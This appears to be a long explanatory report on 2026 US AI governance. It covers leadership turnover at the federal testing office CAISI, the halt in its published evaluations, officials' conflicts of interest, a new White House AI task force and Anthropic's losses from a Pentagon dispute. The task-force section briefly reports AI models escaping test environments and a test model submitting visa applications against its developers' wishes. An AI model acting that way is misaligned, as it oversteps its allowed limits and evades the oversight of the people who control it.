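Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, about two weeks after Trump returned to office. She had held the job for a year and overseen the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In a farewell post quoted by Insurance Journal, she called the institute's mission "vital to the future of AI innovation". The institute then had no permanent director for more than 14 months.

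In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, for a federal AI post. He started on Monday, April 20, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to unnamed sources who spoke to the Washington Post. They said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was then suing the Pentagon. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Post's account.

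The Commerce Department described the episode differently. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. In her account, which relies on unnamed sources, Burns was still onboarding when the department selected someone else.

The two accounts differ on how far Burns had got and who decided against him. Commerce gave no reason for the decision. The Post's explanation depends on anonymous sources, but it fits the timing, since Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products less than two months earlier. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's report, the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic. This is odd, since his LinkedIn profile listed the company as his employer from December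 2024 and anyone checking his background should have known.

Burns's conflict of interest was a legitimate reason to hesitate over him. He would have supervised tests of models from Anthropic, his recent employer, and from its competitors while the government was fighting Anthropic in court. Officials with such a conflict usually sell their shares and stay out of decisions about the company. A CAISI director would have found it hard to stay out of decisions about Anthropic in the month it announced Mythos. But officials could have considered this before they offered him the job.

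His replacement was Chris Fall, a Trump appointee who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall had since spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, a non-profit research organization, and had earlier held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research. During the dispute over Fable 5 in June, he held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models with allies at the G7 summit.

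Fall resigned on July 20. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no stated reason for his departure. A Commerce official told Axios for *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. That is possible, but in its April statement the department called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Nobody has publicly linked his departure to the dispute over Fable 5.

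Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been sworn in as director of NIST three weeks earlier and kept that job. Commerce said in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The Associated Press reported on November 8 that Raman was still filling both roles, and no permanent appointment is publicly known as of early December 2026.

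Meanwhile, the White House was taking closer control of CAISI. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. According to a Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier. That would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

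In November, the Associated Press cited two former officials who said the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Because Raman still officially runs CAISI, this makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision.

### The halt in published evaluations

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed his order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and share its results inside the government.

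The Journal linked the halt to fears that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials also complained that Trump's order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not address that complaint and said only that many agencies were contributing to a "whole-of-government effort".

CAISI had published only a few evaluations of individual models by then. They included joint reports with the British institute on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. CAISI had also run unpublished tests for developers and other agencies.

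Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. Budd supported the NSA's role and accepted that frontier models create security problems, but he argued that published results help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He sent copies to Lutnick, Bessent and the head of the NSA, among others, perhaps because it was unclear who could reverse the decision.

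Publication partly resumed three weeks later. On July 17, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) when it was released. Overall, it was about as capable as an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models compared. The report on Kimi K3 followed on July 23.

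The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. But both July reports were about Chinese models and used American ones only for comparison, and NIST's recent news items include no evaluation devoted to an American model since the halt. They do show that CAISI has resumed publishing guidance. By early December it was seeking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without one. It had also issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

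CAISI has some reason to treat American and Chinese models differently. It often sees American models before release, under agreements that protect company secrets, and a detailed report could show attackers which safeguards to try first. Attackers can get an open-weight Chinese model anyway, so publishing a warning about it does little harm. These differences justify delaying a report on an American model or removing details from it. They are a weaker reason to publish nothing about a model that millions of people already use, and those users have the most to gain from an independent assessment.

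### Who has had influence, and when it shifted

Six officials have had much of the influence over AI policy at different times. Only Lutnick has had formal authority over CAISI throughout.

| Official | Government post | Earlier work | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | AI and crypto czar until March 2026, then a member of the president's science advisory council | Venture capitalist at Craft Ventures | Helped design the 2025 policy; opposed the May 2026 draft order |
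| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House policy adviser on AI; planned to leave by the end of June 2026 | Partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz | Worked with Sacks on the 2025 policy |
| Michael Kratsios | Director of the White House science office | Managing director of Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers | Helped write the Action Plan; was to supervise the CAISI officials moving to the White House |
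| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Lawyer and Republican Party official | Reportedly helped order the halt in CAISI's reports; was to share supervision of the same officials |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Head of the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald | Renamed CAISI; signed the export-control letter |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chair of the investment firm Apollo Global Management | Coordinates federal AI policy from October 2026 |

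Sacks and Krishnan did the most to shape the administration's AI policy in 2025, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Both favoured light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. When Sacks stepped back and Krishnan prepared to leave, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued their work.

Mythos gave officials concerned with security and finance a larger role. Bessent worried about what the model could do to banks, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was receptive and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. The Journal described the June order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross, but by mid-month they were at odds. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokeswoman said the two men were working closely together.

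The export-control letter gave Lutnick a central role. People in the administration had previously complained that he went off message on television and did not fully understand what his department controlled. After the letter, a senior official told Axios, "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem." His department led the technical talks on restoring Fable 5. Cairncross, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the NSA also took part, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). One source thought that was far more agencies than a single technical problem needed.

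In October Trump made Clayton his AI czar and put him in charge of a new task force. This was the third shift in about seven months, after Sacks's departure in March and Lutnick's rise in June. Developers on good terms with one of these offices could not count on it still being in charge when they released their next model.

### Financial interests and ethics waivers

Federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. An agency can waive the ban if it decides the interest is too small to be likely to influence the official. Sacks needed such waivers because he remained a working investor while advising Trump. As a "special government employee", he could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without giving up his firm.

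The White House gave David Sacks two ethics waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related investments, $85 million of which was his own. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman called the suggestion of a conflict false and said his government work had cost him money.

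The number of investments does not show how much any policy was worth to Sacks, and he had argued for light regulation before he joined the government. The waivers are still a concern, because a policy that helps AI companies in general would help many of his holdings at once. Sacks still had influence after he gave up the czar's job and moved to the advisory council. In May, he reportedly called Trump to oppose the draft order.

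Lutnick agreed to give up his stake in Cantor Fitzgerald when he joined the cabinet, and transferred it to trusts for his children. Newmark, a property company that Cantor controls, arranges deals for data centres, so his family can still profit from the growth of AI. The criminal conflict-of-interest law covers the financial interests of an official's spouse and minor children but not those of adult children, although ethics rules on impartiality can require an official to step aside.

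The posts held by Kratsios, Cairncross and Clayton also require Senate confirmation. Nominees for such posts must publish their finances and agree with ethics officials on which assets to sell. A past job at an AI company or investment firm is not in itself a financial interest, but it may still influence how an official sees the industry, which was also the worry about Burns. The administration accepted Kratsios's background at Scale AI and Sacks's continuing investments, so working in the industry clearly did not disqualify people in general. If the Post's sources are right, the administration objected to Anthropic in particular.

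### How turnover affects a testing office

Losing a director can make it harder to hire. A director recruits specialists, decides what they will work on and defends their budget. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time for this. Frontier developers pay far more than the government, so CAISI has to attract people partly through interesting work and stability. Many of the best candidates will have worked for one of a few companies, and they may have concluded from Burns's removal that they could lose the job because of where they used to work.

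The vacancy is documented, and the Associated Press reports that CAISI has lost staff. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, also planned to leave in June, which Axios described as a further loss of technical expertise. What happened to Burns may plausibly have led people to refuse jobs at CAISI, but no public account shows that anyone did so for that reason.

Turnover can also weaken companies' trust. A developer that lends CAISI an unreleased model wants to know which officials will see the test results and how they will use them. If the answer changes every few months, the developer's lawyers may advise it to share less. The move towards the White House adds to this worry, because the results could reach officials who are deciding on a contract or an export licence.

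So far the companies have not visibly pulled back, and no developer is known to have ended its agreement with CAISI. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI less than two weeks after Burns left, although most of the negotiating had probably taken place before then. In early June OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI. Microsoft said in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that combining its experience with the government's expertise would help both to manage security risks. Such statements are easy to make, and they do not show how much a company shares in private.

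CAISI's evaluation methods have held up best through the change in leadership. Evaluations are most useful when officials can compare this year's model with last year's, but a new director might replace the tests or let the people who wrote them leave. CAISI rates models on a common scale, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. It used this scale for GLM-5.2 in the last days of Fall's tenure and again for Kimi K3 three days after he resigned. The Kimi K3 report came out a week after the Chinese company released the model, which is fast for an office that had just lost its director.

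The dates also suggest that the vacancies did not cause the halt in publication. CAISI published its first DeepSeek report in September 2025, when it had no permanent director, and stopped publishing in June 2026, when it had one. The White House told it to stop. A respected director with several years in the job might have resisted the instruction more effectively than Fall could after six weeks.

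### The case for officials the president trusts

The Constitution gives executive power to the president, and voters can hold him responsible for what his officials do. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a president could remove a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because he needs control over the people who carry out his duties. The director of CAISI, who is not a judge or an independent regulator, negotiates with powerful companies for the government and advises on decisions that may affect national security. If the president's staff do not trust the director, they are likely to ignore even good advice.

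Supporters of the move to the White House told the Associated Press that it could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument is serious because an independent office can't protect anyone if nobody consults it. The June order, for example, left CAISI out of the new testing process despite the office's experience.

Critics worry that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, though there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI result. The Associated Press compares CAISI with the federal road-safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results for buyers. A president can reasonably decide how strict car-safety policy should be, but not how a particular car performed in a test. Publishing an evaluation lets other researchers check it, so the halt in reports on American models makes it harder for CAISI to answer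 suspicions about its independence.

The president's right to choose these officials also does not excuse poor choices. Trump could have rejected Burns before Burns started the job, and Commerce could have announced in April that Fall's appointment was only temporary. Officials say they always knew Fall would leave, so they could also have had a successor ready in July.

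## The White House task force on AI

By the autumn of 2026, half a dozen officials were working on AI policy, and some of them disagreed. On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate their work. Its job is to keep America leading in AI while protecting Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton chairs the task force, three other officials help him lead it, and it has 120 days to report. It is separate from the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force and cannot bring lawsuits.

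### A task force created by a social media post

Trump created the task force with a post on Truth Social. No executive order or statute establishing it is publicly known, and none is required, because a president may ask his own officials to meet and advise him. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It cannot issue a rule, fine a company or demand a document, but its members keep the powers of their own offices. If they agree on a policy, the Pentagon can write it into contracts and the FTC can open an investigation.

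Trump could also dissolve the group or extend its deadline with another post. Congress gave a Pentagon committee on the future of AI a firmer basis. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, the statute lists the committee's duties, requires it to meet at least every three months, and requires the deputy defense secretary to report by January 31, 2027.

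The task force's structure will make its work hard to challenge or inspect. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a cabinet secretary's report to the president was not final agency action, because it had no direct effect until the president acted. A developer that wanted to challenge the task force's report would probably have to wait until an agency acted on it. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that the Freedom of Information Act did not cover President Reagan's task force on regulation, which consisted mostly of cabinet members and had little authority of its own. Journalists can still request records from the members' departments.

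The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires many advisory groups to hold open meetings, release their papers and have a balanced membership. It exempts groups that consist wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials. David Sacks, who has left his post as AI czar, could complicate that exemption. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) counts him as a member, while other coverage calls him an outside adviser. His status could matter in court because the D.C. Circuit held, in a 2005 case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, that an outsider counts as a member only if he has a vote or a veto.

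### The members and their earlier disputes

Trump named four leaders: Clayton, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Ruberry reports that Clayton and Ferguson head the group and that the defense secretary is also a member. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds the vice president and the Treasury secretary.

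| Member | Office | What the office is responsible for | Relevant background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of national intelligence | Foreign threats and the work of the intelligence agencies | Chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term |
| Andrew Ferguson | FTC chairman | Consumer protection and competition | His commission argued in July 2026 that federal law overrides some state AI laws |
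| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | New technology for the military | Negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo calling it a risk |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Federal hiring and staff | Former managing partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz |
| JD Vance | Vice president | The president's programme as a whole | Former venture capitalist; some of his staff reportedly opposed the May 2026 draft order |
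| Pete Hegseth | Defense secretary | The armed forces | Designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Banks and the financial system | Supported the June order; joined the calls with Amodei before the export-control letter |
| David Sacks (status disputed) | Co-chair of the president's science advisory council | Outside advice on science and technology | Opposed the May draft order |

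None of the eight is an independent scientist, and none works for CAISI or any other part of the Commerce Department, although Commerce manages the voluntary reviews of new models (Curi 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). The press accounts may have left out some members, so Commerce could still have a seat. CAISI also has an indirect route to the group through Cairncross, who was to share supervision of three CAISI officials and runs one of the task force's working groups with Clayton.

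Five of the eight have worked in the investment industry: Clayton, Kupor, Vance, Bessent and Sacks. According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition among frontier companies. She expects any new rules to come out of a fight between these camps.

Michael's position is awkward because he now helps lead AI policy for the whole industry while Anthropic is still challenging in court the designation that his memo supported. He knows more than most officials about what happens when the military depends on a single company's model, but Anthropic has reason to doubt that he will treat its views the same as its competitors'.

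### The charter and the first meeting

The task force held its first official meeting on Thursday, October 15, and adopted its charter. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started the 120-day period. The task force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government is responsible for, according to a Wall Street Journal interview with Clayton quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The question of federal responsibility is the most important for developers, since two years of orders, letters and contracts have not answered it.

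Officials have shown little interest in new legislation. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be to base regulation on an assumed "static set of knowledge". Technical thresholds do become outdated quickly, but Congress can require regular reviews by law. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires regulators to review the limits on common pollutants every five years.

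Kupor suggested that the task force might divide AI regulation among existing agencies. He and other officials also rely on the safety accord that six companies signed on September 29. They believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have consequences under securities law that rival traditional oversight. If an auditor told a board that the company could not reliably control a model, and the company then assured investors that it could, shareholders could sue for fraud, with the auditor's report as strong evidence. This incentive is real, but it protects shareholders. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could not sue under securities law, and the company's share price might hardly move.

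Another possibility is that Clayton will let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, as Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. This is plausible because Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a body of this kind for stockbrokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Brokers accept this because federal law requires nearly all of them to belong. Without such a law for AI, a developer expelled from the industry's body could keep releasing models.

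In his announcement, Trump said the task force would hear from consumers, public-interest organizations, religious groups, operators of critical infrastructure, and AI companies, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Kupor said he would start with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. Including religious groups is unusual for technology policy. The groups consulted have no vote, and officials choose whom to invite and how much weight to give their views.

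### A reporting system for AI incidents

The task force's most concrete project is a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other problems. Stan reports that Michael is in charge of building it. Over the summer, models from several companies got out of test environments, which shows why the system is needed. In the task force's first case, which was similar, a test model at Anthropic had submitted visa applications.

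That week the four leaders warned all AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. They did not say what would happen to a company that ignored the warning, and the task force cannot impose penalties. But a developer would still have reason to treat the statement as more than advice, because Michael's department had already excluded Anthropic from its systems and Ferguson's can take companies to court. The statement is also closer to a threat than anything in the June order, and this could help a company that later tried to show in court that its cooperation was not voluntary.

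How promptly companies report will depend partly on who receives the reports. Since 1976, American pilots' confidential safety reports to the FAA, which licenses them, have been collected by NASA, which does not. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Under Michael's system, Anthropic would send accounts of its worst failures to an official who has cited its conduct as a reason to distrust it. Developers might report only what they expected to become public anyway. Sending the reports to CAISI would reduce that problem, but CAISI would need more staff and clear rules about which agencies could see them.

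### The advisory council's study

At the same meeting, the task force agreed to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside experts and executives. Gold lists three areas of risk for it to evaluate:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning uses that can be either civilian or military;
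- "model control and accountability".

These areas go well beyond the June order, which has officials measure only a model's skill in cyberattacks. The third area could cover models that act against their developers' instructions, the danger in the visa case and the summer's hacking incidents.

Trump appointed the council's first members on March 25, 2026, as announced in The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). Sacks and Kratsios are the co-chairs. Executive Gov and Mervis (2026), in *Trump’s New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*, between them name all 13:

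| Field | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies that develop frontier models | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sergey Brin (Google) |
| Chips, computers and cloud services | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell), Larry Ellison (Oracle), Safra Catz (formerly Oracle) |
| Investment | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), David Friedberg (The Production Board), Fred Ehrsam (Paradigm) |
| Nuclear energy | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) |
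| University research | John Martinis (University of California, Santa Barbara) |

Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies quantum computing, is the only current academic. By contrast, two-thirds of the 30 members of Biden's council belonged to the national academies of science, engineering and medicine, according to Mervis. Trump's January 2025 order on the council calls for diverse expertise in science, technology, education and innovation, according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*. None of the first 13 members is known mainly for work on biosecurity or on controlling AI systems, which are central to two of the three areas. The council could grow to 24 members, which leaves room for specialists.

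The members know a lot about building and selling AI, which is useful for studying how it fails. Huang's engineers understand what developers can monitor in a data centre, and Zuckerberg's company has had its own incident to learn from. But most of them would also bear the cost of strict recommendations. Two of them, Zuckerberg and Sacks, reportedly helped stop the May draft order, and the council will now advise on much the same subject.

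The choice of companies could matter too. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Trump left Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, off the council. Nobody from Anthropic is among the 13 members either. Meta and Google could therefore help judge what "accountability" should require of three major competitors that have no seat. The council can reduce these problems by taking evidence from outside researchers and publishing it. Unlike the task force, it is an ordinary advisory committee, so the 1972 law generally requires it to discuss its findings in public.

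### How membership can affect the findings

Officials in Washington have a saying, "where you stand depends on where you sit." It goes back to Rufus Miles, a federal budget official in the 1940s, who noticed that an examiner who had criticized an agency's spending began defending it once he worked there. People who change their views this way need not be dishonest, since they notice the problems that their own office has to deal with.

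A task force's membership can affect its work before it has gathered any evidence, because the members choose which questions to ask. Trump made American leadership part of the mandate, and Kupor said the group is under orders not to hold up innovation. It is therefore unlikely to spend much time on whether developers should slow down, although some developers' chief executives called for that in September. With different members, it might also have asked how AI affects employment, or whether a few companies should control the most capable models. The 120-day deadline is a fair reason to leave some subjects out, but the members decide which ones.

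Secret information gives some members an advantage over others. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Hegseth's department includes the NSA. If Clayton tells the group that a foreign government is close to stealing a model, Kupor and Ferguson have few ways to check, and outside scientists have even fewer. Some of this is unavoidable, since publishing the evidence could expose a source. The task force could limit the problem by giving several cleared experts from outside the agencies access to the same files and letting them write a dissent.

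Members may also favour solutions that give their own agencies more to do. If Kupor is right that the report may divide regulation among agencies, the task force's membership will matter. Ferguson can argue that the FTC should police companies' safety promises, and Michael can argue that the Pentagon should receive incident reports. If Commerce has no seat, no member will have the same interest in arguing for CAISI. The Department of Homeland Security is not on the list of known members either.

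There is still a good argument for a group of this kind. Officials are more likely to carry out a plan they wrote than one they receive from a panel of academics, and they know what their agencies can do. The split between Bessent's camp and Sacks's also makes it harder for one view to prevail unchallenged. But it may push the group towards recommendations every member can accept, such as more coordination and more voluntary reporting, and away from the harder question of when the government should be able to stop a release.

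### The National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021

The design of a federal body can greatly affect its work, as an earlier commission on AI shows. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defense authorization act for 2019. Members of six congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 commissioners, and the defense and commerce secretaries chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair.

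Industry had a large share of the seats there too. The commissioners included Catz, then running Oracle, and Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, whose call to the White House in June 2026 preceded the letter to Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also served. But the commission also included a NASA computer scientist, a university president and the founding director of a research centre on technology and security. In June 2020, in a case brought by the privacy group EPIC, a federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow the 1972 law on open meetings and records.

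The commission published its final report, of more than 700 pages, in March 2021, two years after its first full meeting. It urged the government to raise civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and to keep American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. It also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Critics pointed out that these conclusions suited companies that sell computing to the government. But many defence experts without such interests agreed with them, so the commission's membership alone cannot explain them.

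Congress turned some of the commission's advice into law. The commission published recommendations as it worked and drafted legislative text for the committees that had appointed most of its members. Congress used part of this work in the defence authorization act for 2021, which set up a group to plan shared computing resources for AI researchers. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the American chip industry, funding that the commission and many others had urged.

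The Super Intelligence Force has about a sixth as much time and no comparable link to Congress, but its members can act on many of its conclusions themselves. They could, for example, adopt a common form for reporting incidents or set up a single contact for developers. A licensing system would be much harder, because only Congress could create one, and Democrats will control both chambers when the task force's report comes out.

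### The deadline in February 2027

The report is due on February 12, 2027, if the 120 days run from October 15, when the task force adopted its charter. Counting from Trump's announcement on October 4 would make it due on February 1, but Gold's account of the charter supports the later date. The press accounts give no separate deadline for the council's study, which would have to arrive well before mid-February to influence the report.

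The documented work so far consists of the charter, the commissioned study, the warning to companies, and the assignment of the reporting system and the working group on the accord. By December 5, 51 of the 120 days had passed, and no draft, interim finding or proposed rule from the task force was publicly known. The final report goes to Trump and Wiles, who can decide how much of it to publish.

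## Effects on developers, contractors and other governments

The task force has until February 2027 to report, but the administration's earlier decisions have affected companies since the spring of 2026. The effects are easiest to measure at Anthropic, because it described its losses in court in March and published its accounts in the autumn, before selling shares to the public.

### The losses Anthropic claimed in court

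When Anthropic sued on March 9, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, and two other executives gave the court estimates of the damage. The table's figures come from The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

| Business affected | Amount | What the executives told the court |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | Anthropic expected to lose this immediately |
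| All public-sector customers | More than $500 million expected in 2026 | It could shrink or disappear if defence contractors cut ties |
| A partner's project at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | More than $100 million in expected revenue | The partner had switched to a competitor's model |
| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million | The dispute had disrupted them |
| One other contract | $15 million | The customer had paused it |
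| A financial technology company's contract | $10 million | The customer had cut it to $5 million |
| The whole company | "Multiple billions" in 2026 | Rao's estimate of what the government's actions could cost |

The financial technology contract is the loss most clearly tied to government action, because the customer said the "situation" with the Pentagon had made it unwilling to spend more on Claude. The timing of the FDA switch also suggests that government action caused it, though the FDA is a civilian agency and was subject to Trump's order, not to the designation. The disrupted talks are weaker evidence because large contracts often stall for other reasons.

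At a hearing in March, Anthropic's lawyer Michael Mongan said that a financial services company had paused talks on a $50 million contract and that a drug company wanted to shorten its contract by ten months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts, though many of them may have stayed.

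The commercial deals in the table come to about $300 million, far less than "multiple billions". The rest of the estimate depended on how customers would react to the government's measures, including Hegseth's post barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic. Rao adjusted his estimate for how likely each customer was to read those measures as broadly as possible. Four days before the lawsuit, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, had told customers that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. This is compatible with Rao's estimate, because Amodei was describing what the Pentagon's letter required, while Rao was predicting what nervous customers would do.

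Rao's prediction was never fully tested, because Judge Lin blocked the boycott and Trump's order on March 26. On April 3 the General Services Administration restored Anthropic's models to its AI platform and its purchasing schedule, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But the FASCSA designation stayed in force. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that even the judges who refused to suspend it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm".

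### Revenue and the stock offering

Anthropic grew quickly despite the dispute. At the time of the designation it was on course for almost $20 billion in annual revenue, according to Bloomberg. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion from April to June and $17 billion from July to September, compared with $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Revenue rose about 144 percent in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the designation, which implies first-quarter revenue of about $4.8 billion.

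The June shutdown had no obvious effect on these figures either. Almost all of the shutdown fell in the second quarter, when growth was fastest. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and the letter did not cover Anthropic's older models. Growth slowed to about 47 percent in the third quarter, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term computing capacity, but also to $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

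Even with its fast growth, Anthropic could have lost two or three billion dollars of business because of the government, since it took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It also depended little on government customers. It had expected half a billion dollars from the public sector in 2026, which is about 1.5 percent of that nine-month revenue. A developer that relied more on federal contracts would have found it much harder to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

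There is little sign that the government's actions undermined investors' confidence or made it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, as Rao had also warned they could. Investors valued the company at $380 billion around the time of the designation and at $965 billion in a funding round in May, according to Bove. That round came before the June shutdown, but at the end of September, before its November stock offering, Anthropic still had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan.

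Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the company also told investors it might suffer "material revenue losses" and that the government could again restrict its models, as it had in June. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a further warning that the company's position on safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action".

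These disclosures are weak evidence of actual damage. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers list almost anything that might go wrong. Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages. But the warning about another shutdown was more than routine caution, because Commerce had kept the right to reimpose the controls.

### The Pentagon's contracts with other developers

OpenAI, Google and xAI gained military work that Anthropic lost, but their main Pentagon agreements predate the dispute. All four companies signed deals worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records about these deals, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". These became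 the basis for AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

After February 2026, models from OpenAI, xAI and Google took over work Claude had been doing. OpenAI announced its new agreement on the evening of Hegseth's post and later defended it by claiming its safety protections exceeded Anthropic's, according to a Bloomberg headline from early March. On August 31, the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and Grok were joining Gemini on GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, calls the addition long anticipated, so the designation may have affected its timing more than the decision to add the models.

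The exact usage terms are harder to establish. Hegseth's January memorandum gave officials until July 8 to put the "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, and the Pentagon had treated the term as essential in its talks with Anthropic, so the other developers probably accepted it. But many contract records are heavily redacted, and the only contract for classified networks that the government had released by September was OpenAI's. A company can also accept the term and negotiate other protections, such as control over how it trains the model.

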